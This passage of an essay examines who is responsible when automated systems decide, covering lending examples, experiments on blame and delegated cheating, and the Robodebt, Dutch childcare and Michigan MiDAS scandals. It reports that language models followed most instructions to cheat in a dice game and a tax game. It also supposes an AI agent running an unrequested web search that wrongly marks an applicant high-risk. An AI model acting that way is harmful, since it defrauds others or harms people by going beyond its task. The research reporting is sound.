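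Elish's main example, which Yeung retells, is Air France Flight 447. In 2009 the aircraft flew into a storm on its way from Brazil to France, and ice blocked the tubes that measured its airspeed. Without reliable data the autopilot disengaged, as designed, and the surprised pilots faced flashing lights, loud warnings and confusing instruments. They made a series of errors, and all 228 people on board died. Journalists who covered the official report emphasised those errors. According to Elish, they paid too little attention to how automation had changed the pilots' control of the aircraft and created opportunities for new mistakes.

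In a responsibility gap, nobody is to blame, whereas in a moral crumple zone, people blame someone who could do little, and those who could have done more escape blame. If one more person must sign each decision but cannot change the result, the requirement creates a new crumple zone instead of filling a gap.

A lender could use both ideas to defend the same refusal. It could tell the woman that the model produced a score nobody could have predicted, then tell the regulator that a trained officer had the final say. To check either claim, the regulator would need to find out what the officer could see and what would have happened if he had objected.

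The officer also has reasons not to object. Deborah Johnson and Thomas Powers, whom Yeung quotes, predicted that future air traffic controllers would see intervening in an automated system as morally risky. By intervening, a controller takes on responsibility that he could otherwise leave with the system. If the loan officer overrides a refusal and the borrower defaults, he will be held responsible. If he lets the refusal stand, nobody will learn whether it was a mistake. So he lets it stand, and later appears to have approved it.

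Blaming the nearest person can be justified, however. In May 2016 a Tesla in semi-automated mode hit a truck that its autopilot had not detected. Investigators found no defect in the autopilot and concluded that the driver had relied on it too much. Yeung presents the case as an example of blaming the nearest human, but Tesla had told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road. Yet the car checked drivers' attention by measuring force on the steering wheel, which was ineffective. The driver and Tesla could each deserve part of the blame. Cases like these illustrate a pattern but do not show how common it is, and only experiments can establish how people generally assign blame.

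### More than one gap

An officer who is not to blame for the score of 571 may still be unable to explain it, and the woman may care more about the explanation than about blame. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore divide the responsibility gap into four separate gaps. The examples below adapt their division to lending.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone whom others can fairly blame | A self-adjusting model harms a customer in a way that no reasonable person expected |
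| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their own actions to others | The officer cannot tell the woman why she scored 571 |
| Public accountability | The public's ability to get explanations from officials | A state-owned lender cannot explain its refusals to parliament |
| Active responsibility | Awareness of a duty to prevent harm, and the will to act on it | The vendor's engineers never consider what happens to people with wrong records |

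Matthias wrote about the culpability gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reject both the fatalistic view that such gaps are new and intractable and the view that they are a false problem. They are equally critical of proposals to fix everything with one legal or technical tool. For instance, software that explains scores would help the officer answer the woman, but it would not make the engineers think about wrong records.

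Their own answer is to design the whole system of people, rules and software for *meaningful human control*. The idea comes from earlier work by Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, who set two conditions for it, tracking and tracing.

*Tracking* means that the system's behaviour changes when the relevant human reasons change. The woman's score falls if she misses payments, which is a good reason for a lender to hesitate. It does not rise when she gets a job that starts on Monday, because the form has no space for it. After the clerk's mistake, it also responds to another woman's unpaid bill. It is also unclear whose reasons count. The cut-off of 580 closely tracks the lender's interest in profit but does not track the applicant's interests at all.

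*Tracing* means at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects. The senior manager knows she has to answer for the cut-off but may not understand the statistics. The risk team understands the statistics but may believe its job ends with the forecast. If no single person has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility, tracing fails, even if many people have signed the paperwork.

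Neither condition requires a person to look at every application. A careful lender could meet both while automating all its decisions, and another lender could fail both even if an officer confirms two hundred decisions a day.

### Looking back and looking ahead

In her Council of Europe study, Yeung questions whether individual fault should be so central to the debate. She distinguishes *historic* responsibility, which concerns who should answer for something that has happened, from *prospective* responsibility, the duties to produce good outcomes and prevent bad ones. A society needs both. Technology companies' ethics codes, for example, set out duties for the future but usually omit who will take the blame or pay compensation when things go wrong, and no outside body enforces the codes.

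Yeung mainly criticizes Matthias for considering only whether the person who acted chose freely, and neglecting the people who were harmed. His approach also fits human rights badly, because a right can be violated without anyone being at fault. In 2016, for example, Facebook removed the photograph of a naked nine-year-old girl fleeing napalm in the Vietnam War. Yeung argues that if national law requires companies to respect freedom of expression, Facebook would be responsible for violating that freedom, even if software removed the picture automatically and no designer had foreseen the removal.

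A society can make those who cause tangible harm liable only when they are at fault, or regardless of fault. It could also make technology companies contribute to an insurance fund that pays everyone their systems harm, even when victims cannot prove which company caused the damage or the company has gone bankrupt. Yeung considers none of these models obviously best. Each divides the risk differently between those who act and those who may suffer, so the choice is political. She insists that those who profit from these systems must answer for the harm the systems cause. The Council of Europe's *Focus on responsible AI* (2019), which announced the final study, makes the same demand of private companies.

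This is a good answer to half of Matthias's argument. He treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of his article, and concludes that the manufacturer of a learning machine can be neither blameworthy nor liable. The conclusion about liability does not follow, because the law can make a company pay without proof that it could have foreseen the harm. This does not affect his conclusion about blame, since an insurance fund could compensate the executive on the 34th floor even if nobody had done wrong. Compensation also leaves some victims dissatisfied, because they still do not know whether somebody wronged them.

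Yeung's case for prevention is especially strong in consumer credit. She argues that courts are better at remedying serious harm to a few people than slight harm to many. A wrong refusal of a 5,000-euro loan is seldom worth a lawsuit, even if the same error affects thousands of applicants. Yeung therefore favours impact assessments before a company starts using a system and audits afterwards, provided that an outside body can enforce them.

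### Scorecards, learning systems and agents

Matthias's gap hardly arises with an ordinary scorecard. Its points stay the same until somebody changes them, and anyone with the table can work out the 571 by hand. Matthias himself sees no gap with conventional programs, whose errors he always attributes to the programmer. The refused loan is mostly a problem of many hands, because several people made identifiable choices and the woman has no practical way to find out which choices mattered. The officer who signs the letter also risks becoming a moral crumple zone.

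A neural network that the lender trains once and then leaves unchanged is harder to explain, but it will normally give the same answer to the same application. The lender can therefore test it on thousands of old applications before using it to refuse anyone. A lender that skips those tests cannot use the network's complexity as an excuse.

Matthias's argument becomes more serious when a system keeps changing in use or works out its own steps. Suppose a lender gives an AI agent web access and tells it to verify applicants' jobs. The agent also searches for one applicant's name, finds a report of someone else with that name being tried for fraud, and marks her application as high risk. Nobody asked for that search, but the lender still bears responsibility. Someone there gave the agent web access and the power to change risk ratings, and lenders have known for decades that records get attached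 to the wrong person.

The most difficult cases involve systems that belong to different companies. Yeung cites the "flash crash" of 2010, when the stock market plunged for about five minutes and then recovered, as an example of what interacting algorithms can do. A slower version could occur in consumer credit. One lender's software cuts a customer's credit limit as a precaution. Her debt is now a larger share of her available credit, which lowers her credit score, so a second lender's software cuts her limit too. She has not missed a payment, and both lenders' systems worked as intended. The first lenders to cause such a spiral might truthfully say that nobody saw it coming, but once a regulator has warned the industry about it, a lender that leaves its software unchanged has chosen to take the risk.

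## Do people behave and blame differently when a machine decides?

A lender can be responsible for an automated refusal even if none of its staff feel responsible and the public blames no one. But if people cheat more readily through a machine, or the public is more forgiving when software causes the harm, companies have a reason to automate besides cost or accuracy. Researchers have tested both possibilities, mostly with small games and invented stories.

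### Cheating through a machine

*Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* (Tontrup and Sprigman) cites research showing that people often hand self-interested decisions to another person to reduce their own moral responsibility. Delegating to a machine might serve the same purpose. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 13 experiments, starting with a simple game.

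Participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and reported each result, earning one US cent for each point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so honest reports paid 35 cents. Reporting ten sixes paid 60 cents, so a participant could gain at most 25 cents by lying.

The first study had 597 participants in the United States. One group reported the rolls themselves. The other groups had to let a simple program report for them, and each group instructed it in a different way.

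| Who reported | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| A program that followed rules | Specified which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A program that learned from examples | Chose between honest, partly inflated and fully inflated example reports | About 50% |
| A program with a goal | Set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

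In a second study, 801 people played the same game, but those in the program groups could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study. The odds of cheating with examples or a dial were about 13 times the odds with rules or no program in the first study, and about 20 times in the second.

Köbis and colleagues explain this by arguing that people find it morally harder to cheat when they must give an explicit order. Someone who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" has to spell out the lie, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine. This is plausible, but the dial may also have suggested to participants that seeking profit was allowed. The dial also made small lies easy to record, because anyone who stopped one notch short of full accuracy counted as partly cheating. The main results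 held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead, so the scoring does not explain them.

In these two studies, no one gave a vague goal to another person. A manager who tells sales staff to "maximise profit" and asks no questions might cheat through them just as much as through a machine. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in their own words for both a human and a machine. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that people asked for more of it from machines.

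They did find a small difference in a tax game, in which participants earned money by sorting numbers and owed 35% of it to the Red Cross. On average, people wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a human to declare 85.0%.

Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing lost them money. The four language models carried out about 95% in the die game and 60% in the tax game. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and adding an explicit ban to the end of the instructions made them cheat much less. Still, the result suggests that a company that automates may lose staff who would refuse to cheat.

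For a lender, the difference between a rule and a goal probably matters most. Somebody had to write down the 580 cut-off, and a regulator can ask that person to defend it. A pricing model trained to maximise profit is more like the dial. A manager who would never write "charge more to people who don't compare offers" could approve such a model and get the same prices.

### Feeling less responsible

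Köbis and colleagues asked participants about their moral emotions but could not clearly interpret the answers. Their experiments therefore show what people did but provide little evidence of how responsible they felt.

*Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018) measured the feeling of responsibility directly in an experiment with 399 people, mostly students, at the University of Jena. Some of them chose between two ways of paying out real money. The equal option gave everyone in the group 10 euros, while the selfish option gave each decider 12 euros and a recipient, who had no say, 2 euros. Deciders chose either alone or with a partner, who was a person or a computer. With a partner, the selfish payment went ahead only if both chose it. The computer chose the selfish option as often as human deciders had in an earlier session. About 60 people made a real choice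 in each of the three versions.

Before learning the outcome, the deciders rated their responsibility for it from 0 to 100. Those with a human partner felt 14 points less responsible than those who decided alone. Replacing the human partner with a computer made no significant difference (2 points, with a margin of error of about 6.5). Neither guilt nor the share of selfish choices differed significantly between the versions.

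The same averages imply that people with a computer partner felt about 16 points less responsible than people who decided alone, so the computer apparently reduced felt responsibility about as much as a human partner did. These people were not necessarily evading responsibility. The selfish payment needed two votes, so having a partner of either kind gave them less influence over the outcome.

In a conference abstract on the study, Strobel and Kirchkamp (2017) reported a strong effect on perceived responsibility, but in the abstract of the journal version (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2019) they report none. The two abstracts may refer to different comparisons, because the data show a clear effect of having a partner but no clear effect of that partner being a machine.

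Loan officers more often supervise a computer than share a vote with one, and the software limits what they can do. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied that arrangement with 274 online participants, who watched videos of a delivery drone. In each of ten emergencies, the screen listed six possible actions, and participants had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving each participant with six, four, two or one to choose from. The last flight ended in a crash whatever participants did, and they then filled in a questionnaire.

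Participants with a single available action felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else. Feelings of responsibility did not differ significantly among those with two, four and six options. The paper gives no averages, but its test statistic implies that the number of options accounted for over a third of the variation in people's ranked answers, a large effect. Participants did not shift the responsibility to the developer, whom they rated about the same in every group.

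Nobody was at real risk in this experiment, and participants had no experience as drone supervisors. Someone who disagreed with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" might have been denying that they caused the crash rather than that they were to blame for it. Still, participants' answers fit the usual conditions for blame quite well. People with no real choice felt less responsible, and felt that they had known less and done less to cause the crash.

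A loan officer who cannot override a refusal has only one action to choose. In theory, the officer could decline to send the letter. The drone supervisors could likewise reject the only action on offer, but they did so in just 22 of 700 decisions. Faas and colleagues found that two options were enough to keep people feeling responsible, and they warn that designers could exploit this by adding choices that make no difference. A lender could, for example, add a "refer" button that sends the file to a queue nobody reads.

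### Blame inside a lending team

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports the four experiments closest to the case of the refused loan. The 1,801 online participants imagined a bank employee who processes loans with either an AI system or a human colleague. An internal investigation then finds that the team made a serious mistake but does not identify which member caused it. Participants divided the responsibility between the two on a scale from 0 to 100. Some imagined being the employee, and others judged somebody else.

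The table gives the employee's share. The last column is Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages relative to the usual spread of answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Who judged | The mistake | With a colleague | With an AI | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The employee | Discriminatory lending | 40.8 | 47.8 | 0.24 |
| An observer | Falsified client finances | 51.4 | 64.6 | 0.71 |
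| An observer | Wrong file numbers | 53.8 | 65.0 | 0.60 |
| The employee | Loans that clients could not repay | 48.5 | 58.9 | 0.52 |
| An observer | Discriminatory lending | 55.1 | 64.1 | 0.40 |
| The employee | Discriminatory lending | 45.3 | 55.6 | 0.46 |

In every comparison, people gave the employee a larger share when the teammate was an AI. They also saw the employee as freer to act than the AI, which statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect in the study that tested it. Nyilasy and colleagues found no support for two other explanations they tested, that AI threatens people's self-worth and that people see less of a mind in it.

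This pattern fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, but the scale may exaggerate it. Participants could not assign any responsibility to the bank, the vendor or the manager who paired the employee with the software, so any responsibility they took away from the AI had to go to the employee. Kirchkamp and Strobel let people rate their own responsibility separately, with real money at stake, and found no difference between a human and a computer partner. The participants in the bank study had nothing at stake, and the researchers did not register their plans in advance, so they were freer to choose among analyses afterwards.

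The employees in these stories also had real power, since in the first one the team approved the applications and set the amounts. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that the effect might reverse if a story described the employee as bound by procedure. The officer who sent the woman her refusal was bound in this way, but no study in this series has yet tested a story like hers.

### Anger at the company

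A bank might care more about whether people are angry with it than about how they divide the blame inside a team. Most of the evidence on this comes from stories about hiring. In the main experiment of *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022), 770 Americans read about a technology company that hired almost no women. Half learned that a human recruiter had given women lower ratings, and the other half that an algorithm had. Outrage at the discrimination averaged 73 out of 100 for the recruiter and 61 for the algorithm (*d* = 0.42). The first 240 people had shown no significant difference, so the researchers announced a larger sample and recruited more. They found the same pattern in several further samples, including 1,503 people in the United Kingdom, where the gap was smaller (*d* = 0.26).

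Readers were less angry with the algorithm because they were less likely to think it was prejudiced. When another story said a company hostile to women had built the software, people were as outraged as they were at a human recruiter. Among 155 employees of Norwegian firms that supply technology to banks and other financial companies, people were also less outraged by an algorithm than by a person (*d* = 0.34), and the gap was wider among those who said they knew more about AI.

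The company itself gained less from this than the article's title suggests. In one study, 458 people rated their outrage at the company before and after they heard about the discrimination. Beforehand, they were more outraged at a company that screened applicants by algorithm than at one that used a recruiter (24 against 11). Afterwards, the ratings were 65 and 60, and the difference was not significant. In another study, participants compared two discriminating companies side by side and judged the one that used an algorithm slightly less harshly (54 against 60). Bigman and colleagues also report that people were less likely to find a company legally liable when an algorithm had discriminated, although the participants were ordinary people, whose opinions do not determine how a court would rule.

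*People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022), a conference poster, reports the opposite. In four studies with 1,252 people, participants thought that an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who had done the same thing. The poster's abstract gives too little detail to explain why the findings differ, but rivalry between research groups is not the reason, since Bigman worked on both projects.

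*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, reviews earlier research with similarly mixed results. In one experiment, people blamed a human, a group and an AI-driven robot to a similar degree. In another, people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by a machine but expected developers to pay more. People may therefore be less outraged at a company and still want it to pay.

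Even if the outrage gap is real, it probably applies to only some complaints about lending. The theory is that people are less angry at a machine because they are less likely to suspect it of prejudice, which matters when a lender refuses more Black applicants than white ones. If a clerk merges two women's records by mistake, nobody suspects prejudice, so the theory gives no reason to expect less anger when a machine makes the same mistake. Either woman might well be angrier at the machine if she has nobody to talk to. The participants in these experiments were also bystanders, not the people who lost the job or the loan.

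### From the laboratory to the bank

In the die game, one person chose the instruction, knew it was dishonest and kept the money. A lender divides these roles among its risk team, its officers and its owners, who receive most of the profit. An analyst who earns nothing extra from a harsher model has less temptation than a participant in the game. But the analyst never meets the applicants and can point to a manager's signature, and either might make a harmful choice easier. The game does not show whether these two factors outweigh the weaker temptation.

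The drone experiment is a better model of the officer, who has few options and no share in the profit. But a drone supervisor sees the crash within seconds, whereas the officer never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Officers also repeat the task for years, and habit could weaken their feeling of responsibility, though fear of being disciplined by their supervisors could strengthen it.

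None of these studies measured how much responsibility lending staff feel in their jobs. The Norwegian employees were the participants closest to the industry, but they judged a story about hiring. A bank could learn more by removing loan officers' power to override the software in some branches a few months before others, and surveying the officers in both groups. It would also have to record what the officers do, because feeling responsible helps applicants only if it leads someone to report the strange entry that keeps appearing in the credit bureau's files.

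## What happened when governments removed human checks?

Michigan took staff out of thousands of decisions about unemployment benefits in 2013, and Australia did the same with welfare payments in 2015. Both governments then demanded money from large numbers of people who did not owe it. The Dutch tax authority also wrongly reclaimed childcare benefits from tens of thousands of parents, but its staff still handled the cases, and software helped to choose which parents they investigated.

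### What staff did before Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme popularly called Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), investigated it, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the inquiry's overview of what went wrong.

Recipients told the department what they had earned each fortnight, while employers told the tax office what they had paid each worker over the year. The department had compared the two for years, but a mismatch only prompted an inquiry. Each year, staff picked the 20,000 or so files most likely to contain a large overpayment, read each one and contacted the recipient. If that did not explain the mismatch, they required the employer to supply more precise pay records.

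Robodebt was to cover 866,857 mismatches from three financial years. At 20,000 files a year, the old method would have taken 43 years. The government expected the budget package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through the scheme. The government could not save that much if staff had to examine every file.

The department therefore began treating the employer's annual figure as sufficient evidence. It told recipients to explain the mismatch online. If they did not reply or could not explain it, software divided the annual figure into fortnightly amounts and calculated a debt.

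### How averaging created false debts

Suppose a shop worker earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, from July to December. She then loses her job, claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the financial year, and truthfully reports earning nothing. Her employer tells the tax office that it paid her A$26,000 that year. The software spreads this over 26 fortnights and calculates that she earned A$1,000 in each, including the 13 in which she reported no earnings.

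A simplified example illustrates the size of the debt. If a benefit pays A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100, an income of A$1,000 would reduce it by A$450.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Income after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$600 |
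| Benefit the software allows | None claimed | A$150 |
| False debt | None | A$450 |

The false debt comes to A$5,850 over 13 fortnights. Robodebt could add a 10% penalty, bringing it to A$6,435. Averaging also halves the income attributed to her in the months she worked, but she claimed nothing then, so there is no underpayment to offset the debt.

The calculation would have been correct for someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight. It would also have been correct for the shop worker if her employer had reported the exact dates of her job, because the software usually averaged earnings over the period the employer reported. But employers only had to specify the financial year. A phone call to her employer would have revealed when the job ended. In Austaxpolicy, the social policy scholar Peter Whiteford identifies students as a group likely to be harmed by averaging, because the academic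 year and the tax year do not coincide.

### Who had to prove what

The department previously had to establish that a debt existed, but Robodebt left recipients to disprove it, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier. The department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had since closed, and some recipients did not want a former boss to learn they had been on benefits.

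Many recipients never knew they had anything to prove. The department wrote to old addresses and to online accounts that people no longer checked, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40% made contact. The Royal Commission also found that staff had deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people online. Those who did log on could incur a debt by answering truthfully. If the shop worker correctly confirmed that she had earned A$26,000 that year, the software could average it and raise the debt. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

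According to a passage quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the Royal Commission considered "removing the human element" a key factor in the harm Robodebt caused. This is right about the scale of the harm, because in September 2016 the department went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week, far more than staff could have checked.

Having staff do the work would not have been enough, however. In 2015 the department also ran a manual version, in which staff still relied on the employer's figure if the recipient did not reply. A clerk who follows that rule produces the same false debt as the software. The old method protected people because staff had to find out what had happened before they asked for money.

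### The legal advice

Australian law bases each fortnight's benefit on the income for that fortnight. In late 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging income might not be consistent with this law. In February 2015, ministers received a brief which repeated that the law would have to change. A few weeks later, the version for Cabinet omitted averaging and stated that no new legislation was necessary. A Cabinet committee approved that version on 25 March.

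Two inquiries disagree about how the warning disappeared. The Royal Commission found it "not credible" that anyone closely involved believed the plan had fundamentally changed. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's report on a later investigation into six people, concludes that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, told Social Services officials that the scheme would not involve averaging, although he intended averaging to be central to it. Social Services then confirmed that no legislation was needed, and ministers relied on that.

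One of those ministers was Scott Morrison, who later became prime minister. The Royal Commission had rejected part of his evidence as untrue, but the National Anti-Corruption Commission accepted his account, partly because the scheme was one of 51 proposals in his portfolio's budget submission and the committee worked mainly from summaries. The Anti-Corruption Commission heard more than 40 witnesses on a narrower set of events, which is a reason to take its version seriously. But it was looking for personal dishonesty, so a minister or official it cleared may still have done the job badly. The case is also an example of the problem of many hands, because each person relied on an assurance from someone else.

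It concluded that if a competent independent lawyer had examined the plan before it went to Cabinet, the government would very likely have rejected it or approved it only with a change in the law.

### Who noticed

Recipients noticed the errors almost immediately. By December 2016 newspapers were carrying many reports of people with demonstrably wrong debts, some of whom had first learned of the debt from a debt collector. That month the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, wrote to the minister and explained the averaging error. There were also reports of a young man's suicide. The government attacked its critics and insisted that nothing about the system had changed.

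The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, was one of several official bodies that could have stopped the scheme at this point. He began an inquiry in January 2017. Social Services gave him a new legal opinion that supported averaging as a last resort but cited no statute or case for it. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials gave him the 2014 warning with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. In April he reported that the system's rules reflected the law, and ministers quoted him for years.

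Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, cancelled some debts because average income could not prove what someone had earned. The department recalculated those people's debts but kept averaging everyone else's income. It could do this without public notice because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. In August 2018, outside solicitors sent Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful, and Social Services never asked them to finish it.

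Two recipients took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. In September, while the cases were under way, the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. The government stopped relying on averaged income alone in November.

### Who paid

In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancel the debts that others had not yet paid. Recipients had argued unjust enrichment, meaning that the government held money it had no right to keep, and the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose. Such a claim does not require proof that any official knew the scheme was unlawful.

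Compensation for the harm took much longer. Recipients received about A$112 million from a class action in 2022. Their lawyers appealed against that settlement in 2024, after the Royal Commission published evidence the court had not seen. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million on 23 June 2026, plus A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. The lawyers expected to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. People who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028. Caulfield (2026) reported in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* that the company that funded the lawsuit has gone to an appeals court over the payout.

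Reuters' *Australia agrees to record $309m payout to victims of illegal debt recovery* (2025) puts the total cost of repayment and compensation at A$2.4 billion. That figure probably includes cancelled debts, because the refunds and the two compensation sums add up to only A$1.33 billion. Cancelling debts that nobody owed cost the government nothing except savings it had wrongly expected. Estimates of the cancelled amount also differ. The Royal Commission lists A$1.751 billion of write-offs separately from the refunds, while *Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for the inquiry, includes the refunds in a total of A$1.73 billion.

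### Did anyone answer for Robodebt?

The Robodebt Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in July 2023. The NACC at first declined to investigate, arguing in a statement reproduced in IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals* that it was unlikely to find significant new evidence and could not impose sanctions. After complaints, the NACC's inspector found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six, and the NACC reopened the matter.

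In March 2026 it found that two of the six, Withnell and Serena Wilson, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, who had run Human Services.

Neither Withnell nor Wilson, who had both already retired, will face prosecution as a result. The commission can compel witnesses to answer questions, but prosecutors cannot use the key admissions it obtained in this investigation. The commission judged the remaining evidence too weak for a criminal trial. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) takes its title from the reaction of Felicity de Somerville, a Melbourne mother who lost A$11,500 from her bank account without warning in 2017.

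In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission, which enforces officials' code of conduct, announced that 12 current and former officials had breached it 97 times. They included Campbell, whom a different body cleared of corruption. The Public Service Commission largely could not penalize officials who had left the service. The Royal Commission had recommended changing the law to allow a formal disciplinary declaration against former staff and agency heads.

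### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefits in advance, based on parents' estimates, and settled the amount later. Staff checked only some of the claims. From 2013, a model that learned from past cases scored applications for the risk of error, and those with the highest scores went to an official. One of the factors it used was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this use of citizenship was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that officials were not told why the model had selected the files they received.

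The authority's interpretation of the law, not the model, determined the size of the debts. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves, and under this interpretation anyone who could not document the full cost lost the whole year's benefit. If a mother received 9,000 euros towards a bill of 10,000 but could prove payments of only 9,700, the authority could reclaim all 9,000. If officials decided that she had acted intentionally or with gross negligence, they also refused her an ordinary repayment plan.

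Risk selection therefore helped determine who came under scrutiny, while the law determined how much they lost. A fairer model would have spread the ruinous demands more evenly, but under a milder law a wrongful investigation would have been unpleasant and rarely ruinous. Stopping payments to whole groups of parents because officials suspected their childcare agency also caused a good deal of the harm, and this involved no model.

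Parents and their lawyers complained for years, and the national ombudsman criticised the authority in 2017. But the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. Journalists and a few members of parliament kept pursuing the matter, and in December 2020 a parliamentary committee blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. People reviewed these parents' cases, and the parents could appeal to judges, but the reviewers and judges applied the same harsh rule.

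The state has paid at least 30,000 euros to each parent it recognises as a victim. The data protection authority also fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros, which moved money from one public body to another. Prosecutors declined to bring criminal charges. The political consequences were more visible than in Australia, because the whole government resigned in January 2021. Prime Minister Mark Rutte won the election two months later and remained in office.

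### Michigan's fraud software

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013 and cut about a third of its staff around the same time. MiDAS could decide by itself whether a suspicious claim was fraudulent, a decision employees had previously made.

It compared workers' claims with employers' records and flagged differences. One of its methods, almost identical to Robodebt's, spread a quarter's earnings evenly over the weeks. Someone who earned 6,500 dollars in the first half of a 13-week quarter and then lost the job would appear to have earned 500 dollars in every week of unemployment. The agency sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person had stopped using after finding work. Anyone who did not answer within ten days could receive an automatic finding of fraud.

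Australia added a 10% penalty to the debts it claimed from people, but Michigan charged a penalty of four times the disputed benefit, on top of repayment. A person accused of obtaining $1,000 by fraud owed $5,000 plus interest, which the agency could take from their wages and tax refunds.

Claimants' lawyers challenged the system in court, and in 2015 the agency stopped letting MiDAS make findings of fraud alone. Its own review, which it completed in 2017, gave these results:

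| Who made the finding of fraud | Cases | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

An earlier count of some of the automated cases put the error rate at 93%. An error here means that the person had not committed fraud, though some may still have been overpaid. The rate was 44% among cases that staff had helped decide. This does not prove that staff halved the error rate, because they may have handled different kinds of case, but it does suggest that human review has limits.

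The agency refunded about 21 million dollars. A lower court ruled that workers who sued for further damages had missed a six-month deadline. The Michigan Supreme Court revived their case in 2019 and decided in 2022 that they could claim damages from the state for violating their constitutional right to a fair procedure. The state then settled for 20 million dollars. In a separate federal lawsuit against individual officials and the companies that had built MiDAS, an appeals court ruled against the workers in 2023.

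### Where the liability went

Governments remained legally liable in all of these places, but enforcing that liability took years. The Australian Council of Social Service explained the averaging error to a minister almost three years before the government stopped using averaging, and nine and a half years before the court approved the second settlement. In Michigan, the workers' lawsuit took seven years to settle. Meanwhile, people had to live with the debts, and some had already paid them.

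Taxpayers, including the victims, paid for the refunds and compensation, while the officials who designed the schemes did not. A private lender that had to repay as much would lose profits, so its owners have a reason to look for errors. A government department is under less of this pressure, so it depends more on ministers, courts and auditors with access to the facts. In Australia, however, officials misled the Ombudsman and disregarded the tribunal's reasoning.

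These cases do not support the argument that machines are too complicated for anyone to be responsible. Robodebt's central error was a division that a schoolchild could check. Recipients could not understand their debts because officials wrote notices that did not explain them. Only the Dutch authority used a model that learned from data, and even there a written rule caused most of the financial damage. The Australian and Michigan agencies decided to treat silence as evidence of debt or fraud, and the Dutch authority decided that incomplete paperwork cancelled a whole year's benefit. Identifiable people made or approved those choices, although proving what each of them knew was much harder.

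Australia has been slow to change the law on automated decisions. The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework, with published algorithms and a clear way to seek a review. It also suggested a body to audit such systems. The government finished consulting the public in January 2025, but by November 2026 it had not announced when it would publish a draft, according to a Vietnamese news agency report, Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026). Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill in September 2026 that would require agencies to tell people when software had made a decision and to explain that decision.

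The same report describes a warning from the Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian research organisation, about a tool that determines how much home care older people receive. The centre found that the tool often underestimates their needs. Assessors still use the tool with each person but are not allowed to correct the result.

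## Does putting a person in the loop restore oversight?

Australia's home-care assessors are in the loop but cannot oversee the tool they use, because they are not allowed to correct its results. Letting them correct the results would help older people only if the assessors did it well. Lawmakers often assume that human reviewers will use such power well. Researchers have tested this assumption, and several of the tests involved loans.

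### What is the reviewer for?

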